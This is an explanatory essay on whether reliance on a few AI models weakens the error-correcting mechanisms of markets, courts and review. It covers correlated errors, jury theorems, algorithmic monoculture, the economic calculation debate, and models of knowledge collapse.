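# Would Relying on a Few AI Models Weaken the Ways Institutions Correct Their Errors?

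## How institutions catch errors, and why a few AI models might weaken that

Markets, courts and scientific journals make many mistakes, which are tolerable partly because somebody usually finds them. A firm that misreads demand loses money to one that reads it better, and an appeal court can overturn a bad verdict. Such corrections depend on many people judging separately, and on some of them gaining from showing that others are wrong.

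In the 2020s organizations began to hand part of this judging to foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that many organizations use for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. Few companies make the leading ones. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) attributes this to the capital they need, the tendency of data and talent to go where both are already concentrated, and regulation that happens to favour large firms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business that enterprises do through APIs, the connections that let firms use a language model in their own software. The estimate comes from an investor, and market shares change quickly, but nobody disputes that there are few large suppliers.

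Consolidation is when a few AI models, providers or planners come to make decisions that people used to make separately. Critics argue that it would weaken the checks institutions use to correct themselves, so that mistakes would grow larger and spread further.

### Prices, competitive entry and adversarial review

Suppose a supermarket's egg buyer underestimates a town's demand in the week before Easter and sets the price too low. Customers, who know what they need at home, buy all the eggs by ten in the morning, and the manager can see that they would have paid more. She raises the price because she keeps the extra profit. A farmer forty miles away sends his eggs to the town because they now sell for more there, and families who never heard of the shortage see the new price and eat porridge instead. The correction reaches people who don't know what the error was or who made it. It reaches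 them through a price signal, which is the information about scarcity or value that a price carries because people act on what they know when they buy and sell.

Kiesling, in *Markets as Error Correction Processes*, describes how markets correct errors. When something is undervalued, buyers compete for it, its price rises, producers make more of it and consumers look for substitutes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind could hold all the scattered knowledge behind such adjustments. But prices don't correct errors when they leave out a cost. *Econ 101: The Price Is Not Right*, in the magazine *Resources*, gives the example of acid rain, where a power plant that may release sulphur dioxide at will has no reason to count the damage. Traders can also profit from a mistake without correcting it. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2017) points out that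 someone who sells an asset to a buyer who overvalues it makes money without changing the buyer's belief. Kiesling also grants that financial markets have bubbles and bandwagons.

Competitive entry works differently because it changes who makes the decision as well as the decision itself. New suppliers can enter a market and win customers from incumbents that perform badly. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of a superhumanly clever corporation that could still miss the demand for a coffee shop that one resident keeps hearing about from her neighbours. She can open the shop without persuading the corporation's analysts that they misjudged the street. She has reason to be careful because she has invested her own savings, and if she is wrong, the loss is limited to her and her lenders. If she is right, the takings show it, and rivals copy her or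 lose trade. The economist Israel Kirzner called this noticing of other people's errors "entrepreneurial alertness", and *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* adds that realized profit is the feedback alert people learn from.

Adversarial review is checking by someone with the independence and the incentive to find fault, such as a referee, an auditor or an opposing lawyer. Most people encounter it when they buy a house. The seller's agent says the roof is sound, but the buyer pays a surveyor, who climbs into the loft and finds rot. The surveyor had a reason to look, since missing a defect could lead to a lawsuit and damage her reputation. The buyer can now ask for a lower price or walk away. Because the survey is written down, it also lets other people act on the correction. The lender reads it, and the seller, who can no longer claim ignorance, will struggle to sell the house as sound to anyone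 else. Written corrections reach more people in larger institutions, where an appeal ruling binds the lower courts and journals publish retractions to warn later readers.

The manager, the café owner and the surveyor each formed a view without first adopting that of the person who erred, and each stood to gain or lose by it. Independence or a stake in the outcome does little on its own. A surveyor who copies the agent's description will find nothing, however large her liability, while an observant surveyor with no stake in the sale may not bother to check the loft.

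### The argument in premises

Stated in order, with the cases that put each step to the test, the argument runs:

1. Prices, competitive entry and adversarial review catch errors only where people judge independently and face real consequences for being right or wrong. The question whether AI could plan an economy without market prices tests this, and so does a mathematical model of two employers who can share one ranking of candidates.
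2. Consolidation removes some of the independence and some of the consequences. Comparisons of the mistakes that different developers' models make test the claim about independence. The record of new suppliers and new model developers entering their markets tests the claim about consequences.
3. Errors therefore go unnoticed for longer. Peer review by AI models, and other checking that AI models do, is the test.
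4. Errors also strike everywhere at once. Three cases bear on this: four million job applications that one vendor screened, financial markets in which AI models trade, and the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, in June 2026.

If all four hold, failures become larger and more widespread, possibly even where each model makes fewer errors than the people it replaced. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) concludes that a tool more accurate than its alternatives could still lower the quality of legal decisions once every legal office relies on it.

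The claim that errors last longer and the claim that they affect many institutions at once need separate evidence. When a provider's servers go down, thousands of firms stop at once, but they all notice within a minute. A slight bias in how one firm's software reads foreign diplomas might last for years and harm nobody outside that firm. Errors that are both widespread and long-lasting are the most worrying, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains how they could arise. When three engineers inspect a bridge and agree that it is safe, we treat their agreement as evidence. But if they share a blind spot, they will agree just as confidently when they are wrong, and a supervisor who looks only for disagreement won't notice the problem.

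Errors will not necessarily go uncorrected just because a few companies supply the models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this objection in its discussion of concentrated power, arguing that concentration does not by itself establish catastrophe and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether consolidation removes independence and consequences, and on how much of each it removes, which may be very little.

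### One provider, one model, one planner

People who warn about "relying on a few AIs" may mean any of three situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

Many organizations may buy from one provider and still use different models, since a provider can sell several that differ in size, training and behavior. Each organization also decides for itself what to do with the answers. But they all depend on the provider for access, so a power failure, a court order or a change in the terms of service can cut them all off at once, even if their models never make the same mistake.

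Many organizations may instead use the same model without sharing a provider. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and five hundred banks run it on their own machines. No company can switch it off for all of them, but if the model misreads a certain kind of income statement, all five hundred banks make the same error. This is a monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Gradient Institute notes that systems built on nominally different models can still form a monoculture if the models' data, architectures and training methods are close enough. The banks still compete, though, so one that discovers the error can take the others' best customers.

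A single planner can decide for everyone even without a common model or provider behind the decision. A ministry that allocates a country's steel could consult five models from five suppliers, or none. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, began its work decades before language models existed. However varied the advice, nobody else can act on a different view with their own resources, so there is no other result to compare with the planner's. Drago and Laine are describing this case when they warn that a single system with total control over the world would be a single point of failure.

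The distinction between outages and shared mistakes matters when institutions pay for remedies. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a blog essay on public-sector AI, raises concerns that there are few developers, that their models are similar, and that nearly all of them run on Nvidia's chips. For the hardware problem, it cites as a precedent the US Department of Defense's second-source policy, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two separate plants be able to make each critical military component. Having a second plant protects against a fire at the first but not against a design flaw, because both plants make the same part. Similarly, an agency that contracts with two resellers of one model has protected itself against an outage but not against shared mistakes.

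### The arithmetic of independence

Reviewers catch fewer errors as a group when they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in the documents they read. If their misses are independent, a flaw gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss exactly the same flaws, 10% of flaws get past all three, which is a hundred times as many, even though each reviewer's accuracy is the same in both cases.

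Real reviewers fall somewhere between these two extremes, and a small shared blind spot puts them closer to the worse one than one might guess. Suppose all three reviewers miss the same 5% of flaws because they went to the same school, and each independently misses about one in nineteen of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they now miss 5.01%, almost all of it because of the shared blind spot. Adding ninety-seven more reviewers from the same school would only lower that to 5%.

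Mistakes that different judges make on the same items more often than chance would produce are correlated errors. Where judges give estimates and someone takes the average, there is an exact way to say what the correlation costs. Let each judge's error have variance *v* (a measure of how widely it scatters), and let the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average of *n* such judges then has error variance

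*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*,

while the average of *m* fully independent judges has error variance *v* / *m*. Set the two equal, solve for *m*, and the result is the effective number of judges, the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated group:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. As *n* grows, the expression approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent judges.

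| Correlation *r* | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between judges, which few people would notice in a committee, makes a hundred of them worth only about nine independent judges. Survey statisticians have used a formula of the same form as the one behind this figure since the 1960s. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived the corresponding limits for combining estimates and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The subtitle of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) still described Clemen and Winkler's result as surprising. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models were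 worth about 2.2 independent ones, though *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models are judged to agree too much depends on the baseline the analyst picks.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also concerns averages, so the joint miss rate is the better guide when one judge can stop the process, as when any of three reviewers can block a document.

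For votes, the classic result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that a group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It also assumes that each member has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether any other is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If *p* is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. This happens because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big enough group settles close to *p*, which is more than half.

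The theorem's weak point is its assumption that votes are independent, which fails mainly because voters share influences, not because they copy each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but they have still all heard the same witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such shared influences common causes. They include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even the heat in the courtroom. Common causes usually make votes correlate positively, so if one juror errs, the next is more likely to err too.

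Within a group of trials that share the same common causes, the jurors' votes may well be independent, but in some of these groups the theorem's other assumption fails, because jurors are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. When a convincing witness is lying, for example, each juror is more likely to be wrong, and a larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that large groups may well be more reliable than small ones, but that the promise of near-infallibility is untenable.

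A shared foundation model is a very strong common cause of the decisions made with it. Suppose two loan officers in different cities have never met, but both paste applications into the same model. They would pass every ordinary test of independence, yet they can still make the same errors, and nothing in either office would show it.

### People were never independent either

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue the other side in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, first disputing the assumption that separate human judges make independent errors. Theoretical models that favour polyculture, in which decision-makers use different models or methods whose errors are at least partly independent, usually treat those errors as fully independent. But human judges share biases: hiring managers at unrelated firms tend to overrate good-looking candidates and underrate those who speak with a non-native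 accent, so an applicant who meets that prejudice at one firm is likely to meet it at the next. Kohli estimates that on a simple language task, ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The exact figures are unreliable because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, but they are well below ten.

When people's errors correlate, a shared model can be more accurate than a group of them without being exceptional. By the formula above, if people's errors correlate at 0.3, averaging any number of their judgments can't bring the error variance below 30% of one person's. A single model with a lower error variance than that is more accurate than the group's average. Similarly, a model that misses 4% of flaws does better than a thousand of the reviewers from one school, who together miss 5%. Most decisions are also made without a panel, so the model often needs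 to be more accurate than only one recruiter or loan officer, who may be tired.

This seems right as far as average accuracy goes. Whether it settles the matter depends on whether one cares more about how many errors occur or about whether they occur together. If a thousand banks each have an independent 1% chance per year of a ruinous misjudgment, about ten fail every year, and the other 990 take on their customers. If all of them rely on one model with a 0.5% chance, the expected number of failures halves to five a year, but all thousand banks fail together about once every two hundred years, with no failures in between. A central bank would not accept that trade, though someone who runs an employment agency might gladly do so.

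Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture can keep the benefits of diversity, because the common system could in principle be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several different models. They simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates of varying quality, whom each firm assessed with some random error. The quality of those hired was lowest when all firms shared one ordinary assessment, higher when each firm used its own, and highest when every firm used the average of all the separate assessments, because each decision then drew on every firm's information. The simulation gives those assessments independent errors, so the gain from combining real models would shrink as their effective number fell. They also doubt that such pooling is always practical, since combining the judgment of every hiring manager requires asking all of them, and an algorithm is meant to avoid that work.

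Institutions rely on competition to correct the errors their other checks miss. If every firm follows one ranking that overlooks good people, a firm that finds those people can hire them cheaply, so a shared ranking that lasts must be accurate enough to leave few such people for a new firm to find. This is a strong reply to worries about monoculture as long as new firms can enter the market. But it relies on competition, one of the three correction channels, to make up for the weakening of another, and it would fail if consolidation closed both.

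The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns discovery. If everyone in a town picks restaurants from one shared table of ratings, a good new restaurant can have an unlucky first week, get a low score, and never have another customer whose experience might correct it. With four separate guidebooks, the restaurant would have four chances. They prove that when people always choose what looks best so far, and enough of them choose in turn, a population that shares all its information is more likely to end up wrong about which option is best than one divided into groups that learn separately. This supports the claim that errors under consolidation go unnoticed for longer, because the system stops collecting the evidence that would expose them.

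Developers could program a common system to try unpromising options, but its users may not want that. Few people would buy a car that is probably second-best so that later buyers can learn from it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show some lower-ranked results in order to learn, and that users have not left them for services that never experiment.

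## Whether AI could plan an economy without market prices

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan its industry sensibly. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, planners can't tell whether a ton of steel does more good in a bridge or in a tractor. Replies from other economists began a long dispute about how much a central authority can know, and AI has reopened it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the main reason for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge, which makes centralized control more feasible and often more efficient.

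Their chapter is mostly about firms, though it also mentions whole economies. If they are right, the first premise of the argument against consolidation is doubtful, because a planner that already had everyone's knowledge would have much less need for separate judges to catch its mistakes.

### Hayek's tin and Lange's planning board

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig set out to revise Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek granted that if one mind had all the relevant information about preferences and resources, it could work out the best use of those resources by logic. But he argued that nobody ever has it, because the information is scattered among many people and much of it concerns passing local circumstances. A shipper, for example, earns his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine. Such facts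 may be worth money for only an afternoon, and they don't appear in textbooks.

Hayek's example is tin, which might become scarcer because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. In either case, as with the Easter eggs, the price rises and distant users economize without knowing why. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, so the effect spreads to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though nobody had to identify them or tell them to.

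Hayek also wrote that even a single mind with complete data couldn't rethink the whole economy every time something small changed. It would have to assign each scarce resource a number summarizing what it was worth in all its uses, and then use those numbers to adjust. So an AI planner, however intelligent, would need something like prices, and the dispute is about whether it could find the right ones without people trading.

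The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that a planning board could find workable prices for capital goods without a market in them. In his scheme, people still choose their jobs and spend their wages in ordinary markets, but the state owns the factories and a Central Planning Board sets the price of every capital good. Factory managers must take these prices as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel when stocks run short and lowers it when they pile up. By trial and error, it approaches the prices a market would have reached, without knowing local details such as where steamers are or which machines are idle.

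This is a good reply to the objection that a planner must solve millions of equations before the factories can open. The board does what the supermarket manager did with her eggs. Hayek objected in 1940 that it would do so slowly and coarsely, revising prices at intervals and for whole classes of goods, whereas a market can price one used lathe in one town on one morning. Much of that objection no longer holds, because software can reprice millions of items in minutes. Lange expected this, and late in life he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay against the idea that AI has vindicated him, quotes the remark.

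The managers are a harder problem for Lange. Suppose one of them orders ten lathes to make a gadget that nobody will want. The board correctly raises the price of lathes because they are short, but the manager is spending the state's money and will lose none of his own. The board can dismiss him when the gadgets fail to sell, but it must then decide whom to trust with lathes in future. In a market, many lenders and owners make that decision, and they disagree with one another and lose money if they choose badly. Lange had also conceded much of the argument about planning without prices, since his board plans by adjusting them.

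### Three obstacles to central planning

People who say that a planner can't know enough may mean that there are too many facts to process, that people can't write the facts down, or that the facts don't exist until people choose and compete. Extra computing power helps with some of these obstacles much more than with others.

AI helps planners most with the number of facts they must process. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for economic planning, which the authorities rejected as too expensive. Computers have improved greatly since then. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, while AI models can take in hundreds of pages, or even a couple of thousand, at once. This capacity would nearly be enough if quantity were the whole difficulty, but Hayek's objection was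 about obtaining the data. He had already granted that logic could solve the problem once someone had it.

He was more confident that the difficulty of writing knowledge down would be an obstacle. He argued that statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and that a decision may depend on those differences. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later described tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time on a loan, though she couldn't list the cues.

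She may not need to list them. A model trained on recordings of many such meetings might learn which loans fail. Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that a lending meeting is less like driving because it involves interpreting a person's intentions. It adds that somebody always has to decide what to record, so the data may leave out the handshake. That is fair, but bank managers overlook things too, and a lender could test the claim by comparing the manager's bad loans with the model's. Computing power and better sensors probably remove part of this obstacle, though how much will vary by trade.

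They help much less with facts that don't exist yet. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of grapefruit-flavoured sparkling water. Most people couldn't say until they faced the choice, perhaps at an airport where they could fill a bottle free or pay $1.99, or in a café after a five-mile walk in the heat. The difficulty is clearer with new products. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. The Cosmos Institute argues that a larger survey wouldn't have found the demand either, because people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on AI and socialist planning, argues that the missing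 information is opportunity costs, the value of whatever people give up when they choose, and that only competitive bidding can reveal them.

Davidson's further claim, that AI is entirely backward-looking because all its training data come from the past, is too strong. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and another that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. In such cases a computer can immediately check each new idea against the rules of the game or of arithmetic. It has no comparable way to check an idea for a consumer product. An AI model might well have thought of the Walkman, but somebody would still have had to make some and offer them to people who could spend the money on something else to learn whether it was a good idea.

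A planner could run that trial too, by putting a few thousand players in state shops and seeing whether they sold. But if there is only one planner, nobody else can run the trials it rejects, so a good idea it turns down may never be tested. Had Morita's colleagues overruled him, another company could still have tried the same idea with its own money.

### How headquarters could come to own local knowledge

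Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model deals with knowledge that is hard to write down or process. The model comes from the property-rights theory of the firm, which economists developed in the 1980s to explain who should own what when no contract can cover everything that might happen.

Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters improves the supply of ingredients. They then divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it would add across every order in which the three could join the business. Each party supplies all of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort earns, so they all tend to do too little. The best ownership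 arrangement is the one that most offsets this shortfall in effort.

A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters break down, which gives her more reason to learn about the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together, for instance by moving staff to whichever is busier. Let *λ* be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of a little extra effort by a manager, and let *α* be the share of that value she could obtain alone. Count the value of her extra effort as 1 when she works with headquarters and a single café. Under the Shapley value, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is then *λ*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

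*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If she could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, headquarters should own the cafés when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%. Headquarters may be the better owner even below that threshold, because owning the cafés also gives it more reason to put in effort.

This result does not hold when knowledge is dispersed. Suppose that a café earns nothing without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and that only its manager can hold that knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other café is useless to it without the other manager, even if headquarters owns the building, so coordination adds nothing to that bargain. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the buildings, but each manager loses her fallback if headquarters owns her building. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

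AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Models can search scanned records, learn habits of judgment from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person would have noticed. Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now see in checkout data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which once only a shopkeeper might have known. When headquarters can own this knowledge along with the building, coordination becomes worthwhile again, and the result depends on whether *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

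Headquarters must also be able to use what it owns. If a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition for similar managers becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 25 of them should own all 100 only if *λ* is above about 4.8. If AI lets it follow all 100, *λ* only has to be above about 1.2.

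The algebra is correct, but it can't establish how far centralization should go because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate *λ* or *α*. They also accept that some decisions will stay local. People handle rare cases better than models that have seen few examples, and a rover on Mars can't wait for a reply from Earth that may take up to 21 minutes. The law may also require a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

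Two features of the model limit how far it applies to a whole economy. First, it assumes that what each arrangement would earn is already known, and a café's earnings are known because customers pay a price for coffee and can buy it elsewhere. Hayek complained that theorists who treat such data as given "assume the problem away". Second, the model runs only once. A manager learns her neighbourhood's tastes and headquarters records them, but the model doesn't cover what happens when those tastes change and somebody has to learn them again.

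### The evidence from shops, and Goldfarb's reply

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that prescribed when each shop should mix dough, bake, and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", co-founder Debbi Fields explained. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide which items each store would stock. Since the 1970s the four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from under 15% to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research that finds that companies grow larger when they spend heavily on information technology.

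Nearly all of this happened before the AI that their chapter is about, and they warn that past trends need not continue. A chain can also gain a larger share of sales because it buys cheaply, while its managers keep their freedom, so a growing share doesn't show that decisions are made centrally. The most direct trial they mention is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small online shop. The model made some very bad choices, and the shop didn't make a profit. Models have improved quickly since then, so this failure isn't strong evidence against them either.

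In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI might instead decentralize decisions. In many franchises, headquarters has the tacit knowledge, such as skill in marketing and in managing suppliers, while the local routine is already in a manual. If AI makes the skills of headquarters transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites a study in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and a survey in which 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. He also doubts that a model of a single firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could spread outwards from the center, but they expect centralization wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. The outcome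 depends on whether AI copies central or local knowledge more easily, which neither side has measured.

Even if Goldfarb is right, decisions may become less independent. If ten thousand café owners left their chains and all asked the same model what to stock, ownership would be more dispersed, but stocking decisions would depend on fewer independent judgments than when several rival chains employed their own buyers. The owners would still compete, though, like the banks that share one open-weight model.

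### Planning inside firms that face outside prices

Advocates of economic planning often cite Walmart and Amazon. Each company is larger than some national economies, and neither uses an internal market to decide which warehouse serves which town. These advocates ask why planning that works inside such companies shouldn't work everywhere.

Davidson answers with an argument from the American economist Murray Rothbard, who held that a firm can value what it makes for itself only because other people trade the same thing. An oil company that owns both wells and refineries, for example, can work out whether its refineries make money because it can charge them the market price of crude oil on paper. If it bought every well and refinery in the world, that price would disappear, and a wasteful refinery could look as good as an efficient one. Rothbard concluded that planning gets worse as a firm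 absorbs the markets it needs for comparison, and that one firm owning everything could not make such calculations at all. Hayek similarly noted that even a large factory relies on outside suppliers for roof tiles, stationery and many other things it can't foresee needing.

Davidson's historical evidence for this is less convincing. In 1924 a downturn revealed that General Motors, which had built elaborate central controls, had no reliable figures on how many of its cars people were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had to set up reports from dealers and pay an outside firm for data on new registrations. Davidson takes this to show that planning inside a firm needs information from outside markets. But General Motors lacked sales figures, the kind of data Walmart later collected by satellite. The episode fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view at least as well as Rothbard's.

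When Walmart considers building a warehouse, it compares the cost of land, wages and diesel. Other firms and households helped to set those prices by bidding for the same things. If Walmart plans badly, its customers can go to Target and its investors can sell their shares. So its success is evidence that headquarters can now run more shops well than it once could, but it is very little evidence that an economy could do without prices, because no firm has ever had to plan without them.

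Most plausible forms of consolidation fall between Walmart and a single national planner. An economy of ten enormous firms would still have prices, since the firms would trade with one another and with the public. But each price would reflect fewer separate judgments, and fewer people would have the means to act if they thought the planners were wrong. Rothbard's argument doesn't establish how few firms there would have to be for this to become serious. It also relies on the assumption that outside prices reflect what different people know. That may be less true when AI models do the trading, which some experiments with AI traders have begun to test.

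### Who controls the information

Even if AI could overcome all these obstacles, central planning would still be dangerous because of the power it gives the planner, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. His example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and caused the famine by using it to take as much grain as possible from the region, not by failing to compute the right allocation. Better data would not have corrected that decision, and might have helped him find more grain.

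Acemoglu also thinks that AI may undermine Hayek's confidence in markets. Hayek assumed that a market economy would leave information in many hands. But Alphabet and Microsoft, which Acemoglu named as the leaders in AI when he was writing, are in the business of centralizing information, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. More companies have joined the leaders since then, though there are still few of them. Information can become centralized in this way through millions of voluntary purchases, without a planning ministry. Acemoglu concludes that governments may have to regulate to keep information decentralized, although people have usually cited Hayek as a reason not to regulate. The column doesn't propose a particular rule.

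### When people ask a model instead of learning

A headquarters that has last year's local knowledge still needs people to learn what has changed since. AI models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they are trained largely on what people find out and publish. If people ask a model instead of investigating for themselves, they may stop producing the material that made its answers good.

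Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar turn this worry into a mathematical model. In it, good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to a whole community, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, helps with a single case. The main assumptions are these:

- Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.
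- Study produces both kinds at once, but people study only to solve their own problems. The example in Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from MIT, is an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug. She gains a working system, while her write-up on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps strangers.
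- AI gives context-specific advice. In the basic version it adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, treatments and financial products appear.

Let *X* be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts they all need. Let *E* be what everyone's study adds to it in one period, and let *s* be the amount of uncertainty that change in the world adds. The next period's stock is then

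1 / (*s* + 1/(*X* + *E*)).

With *s* at 0.1 and a stock of 5, study has to add 5 in every period to keep the stock constant. If people get good advice from AI and their study adds only 3, the stock falls to about 4.4. If they kept adding 3, it would settle near 4.2. But in the model they study even less as the stock falls, because context-specific learning is worth less to someone who has less general knowledge to combine it with. The stock then falls again, which further reduces the reward for study.

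Whether this decline stops depends on how sharply people cut back on study. If a 1% fall in the reward for study reduces study by less than 4%, the community settles at a lower but stable level of knowledge. If it reduces study by more than 4%, a community that starts below a certain level of knowledge eventually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, and once AI passes a certain accuracy, every community loses its general knowledge wherever it started. People's welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of AI at first and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could do best by suppressing AI advice until knowledge had recovered and then permanently capping its accuracy. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps, which seems preferable to deliberately making medical advice less accurate.

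Total collapse depends on that figure of 4%, and nobody has measured the real figure. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists this among five criticisms of the model. For comparison, economists usually find that a 1% change in wages changes the hours people work by well under 1%, though it is easier to skip some reading than to skip work. The threshold also depends on the model's equations. If what people contribute to public knowledge is proportional to the square of how much they study, a response above 2% is enough for total collapse.

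Another of the five criticisms is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where AI makes its own discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each period are identical and that generations don't overlap, and argues that overlap would change the stability results. These objections weaken the prediction of total collapse much more than the prediction that public knowledge will shrink.

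Stack Overflow provides some evidence on the smaller claim. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, compared activity there with activity on Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to those sites. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* criticizes the model but accepts that figure. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

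The comparison with other sites makes it unlikely that programmers were simply tiring of forums. The decline was also similar among experienced and inexperienced users, so it wasn't only a loss of beginners' repeated questions. Still, a fall in posts doesn't show that programmers know less, or how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for learning, because nobody knows how much that reward fell. The Stone Center calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Some of the missing knowledge may also have moved into chatbot providers' logs. When a programmer works through a rare bug with a chatbot, the conversation can leave a record that the provider may learn from but other programmers and rival developers can't.

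Public knowledge could shrink in this way even if people consulted a hundred different models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when there is only one. In the paper's mathematical model, each person starts with one imperfect piece of evidence and repeatedly moves towards the views of the people they listen to. An AI system takes a weighted average of everyone's views and feeds it back to them. The paper measures error as the distance between the final consensus and a simple average of the original evidence.

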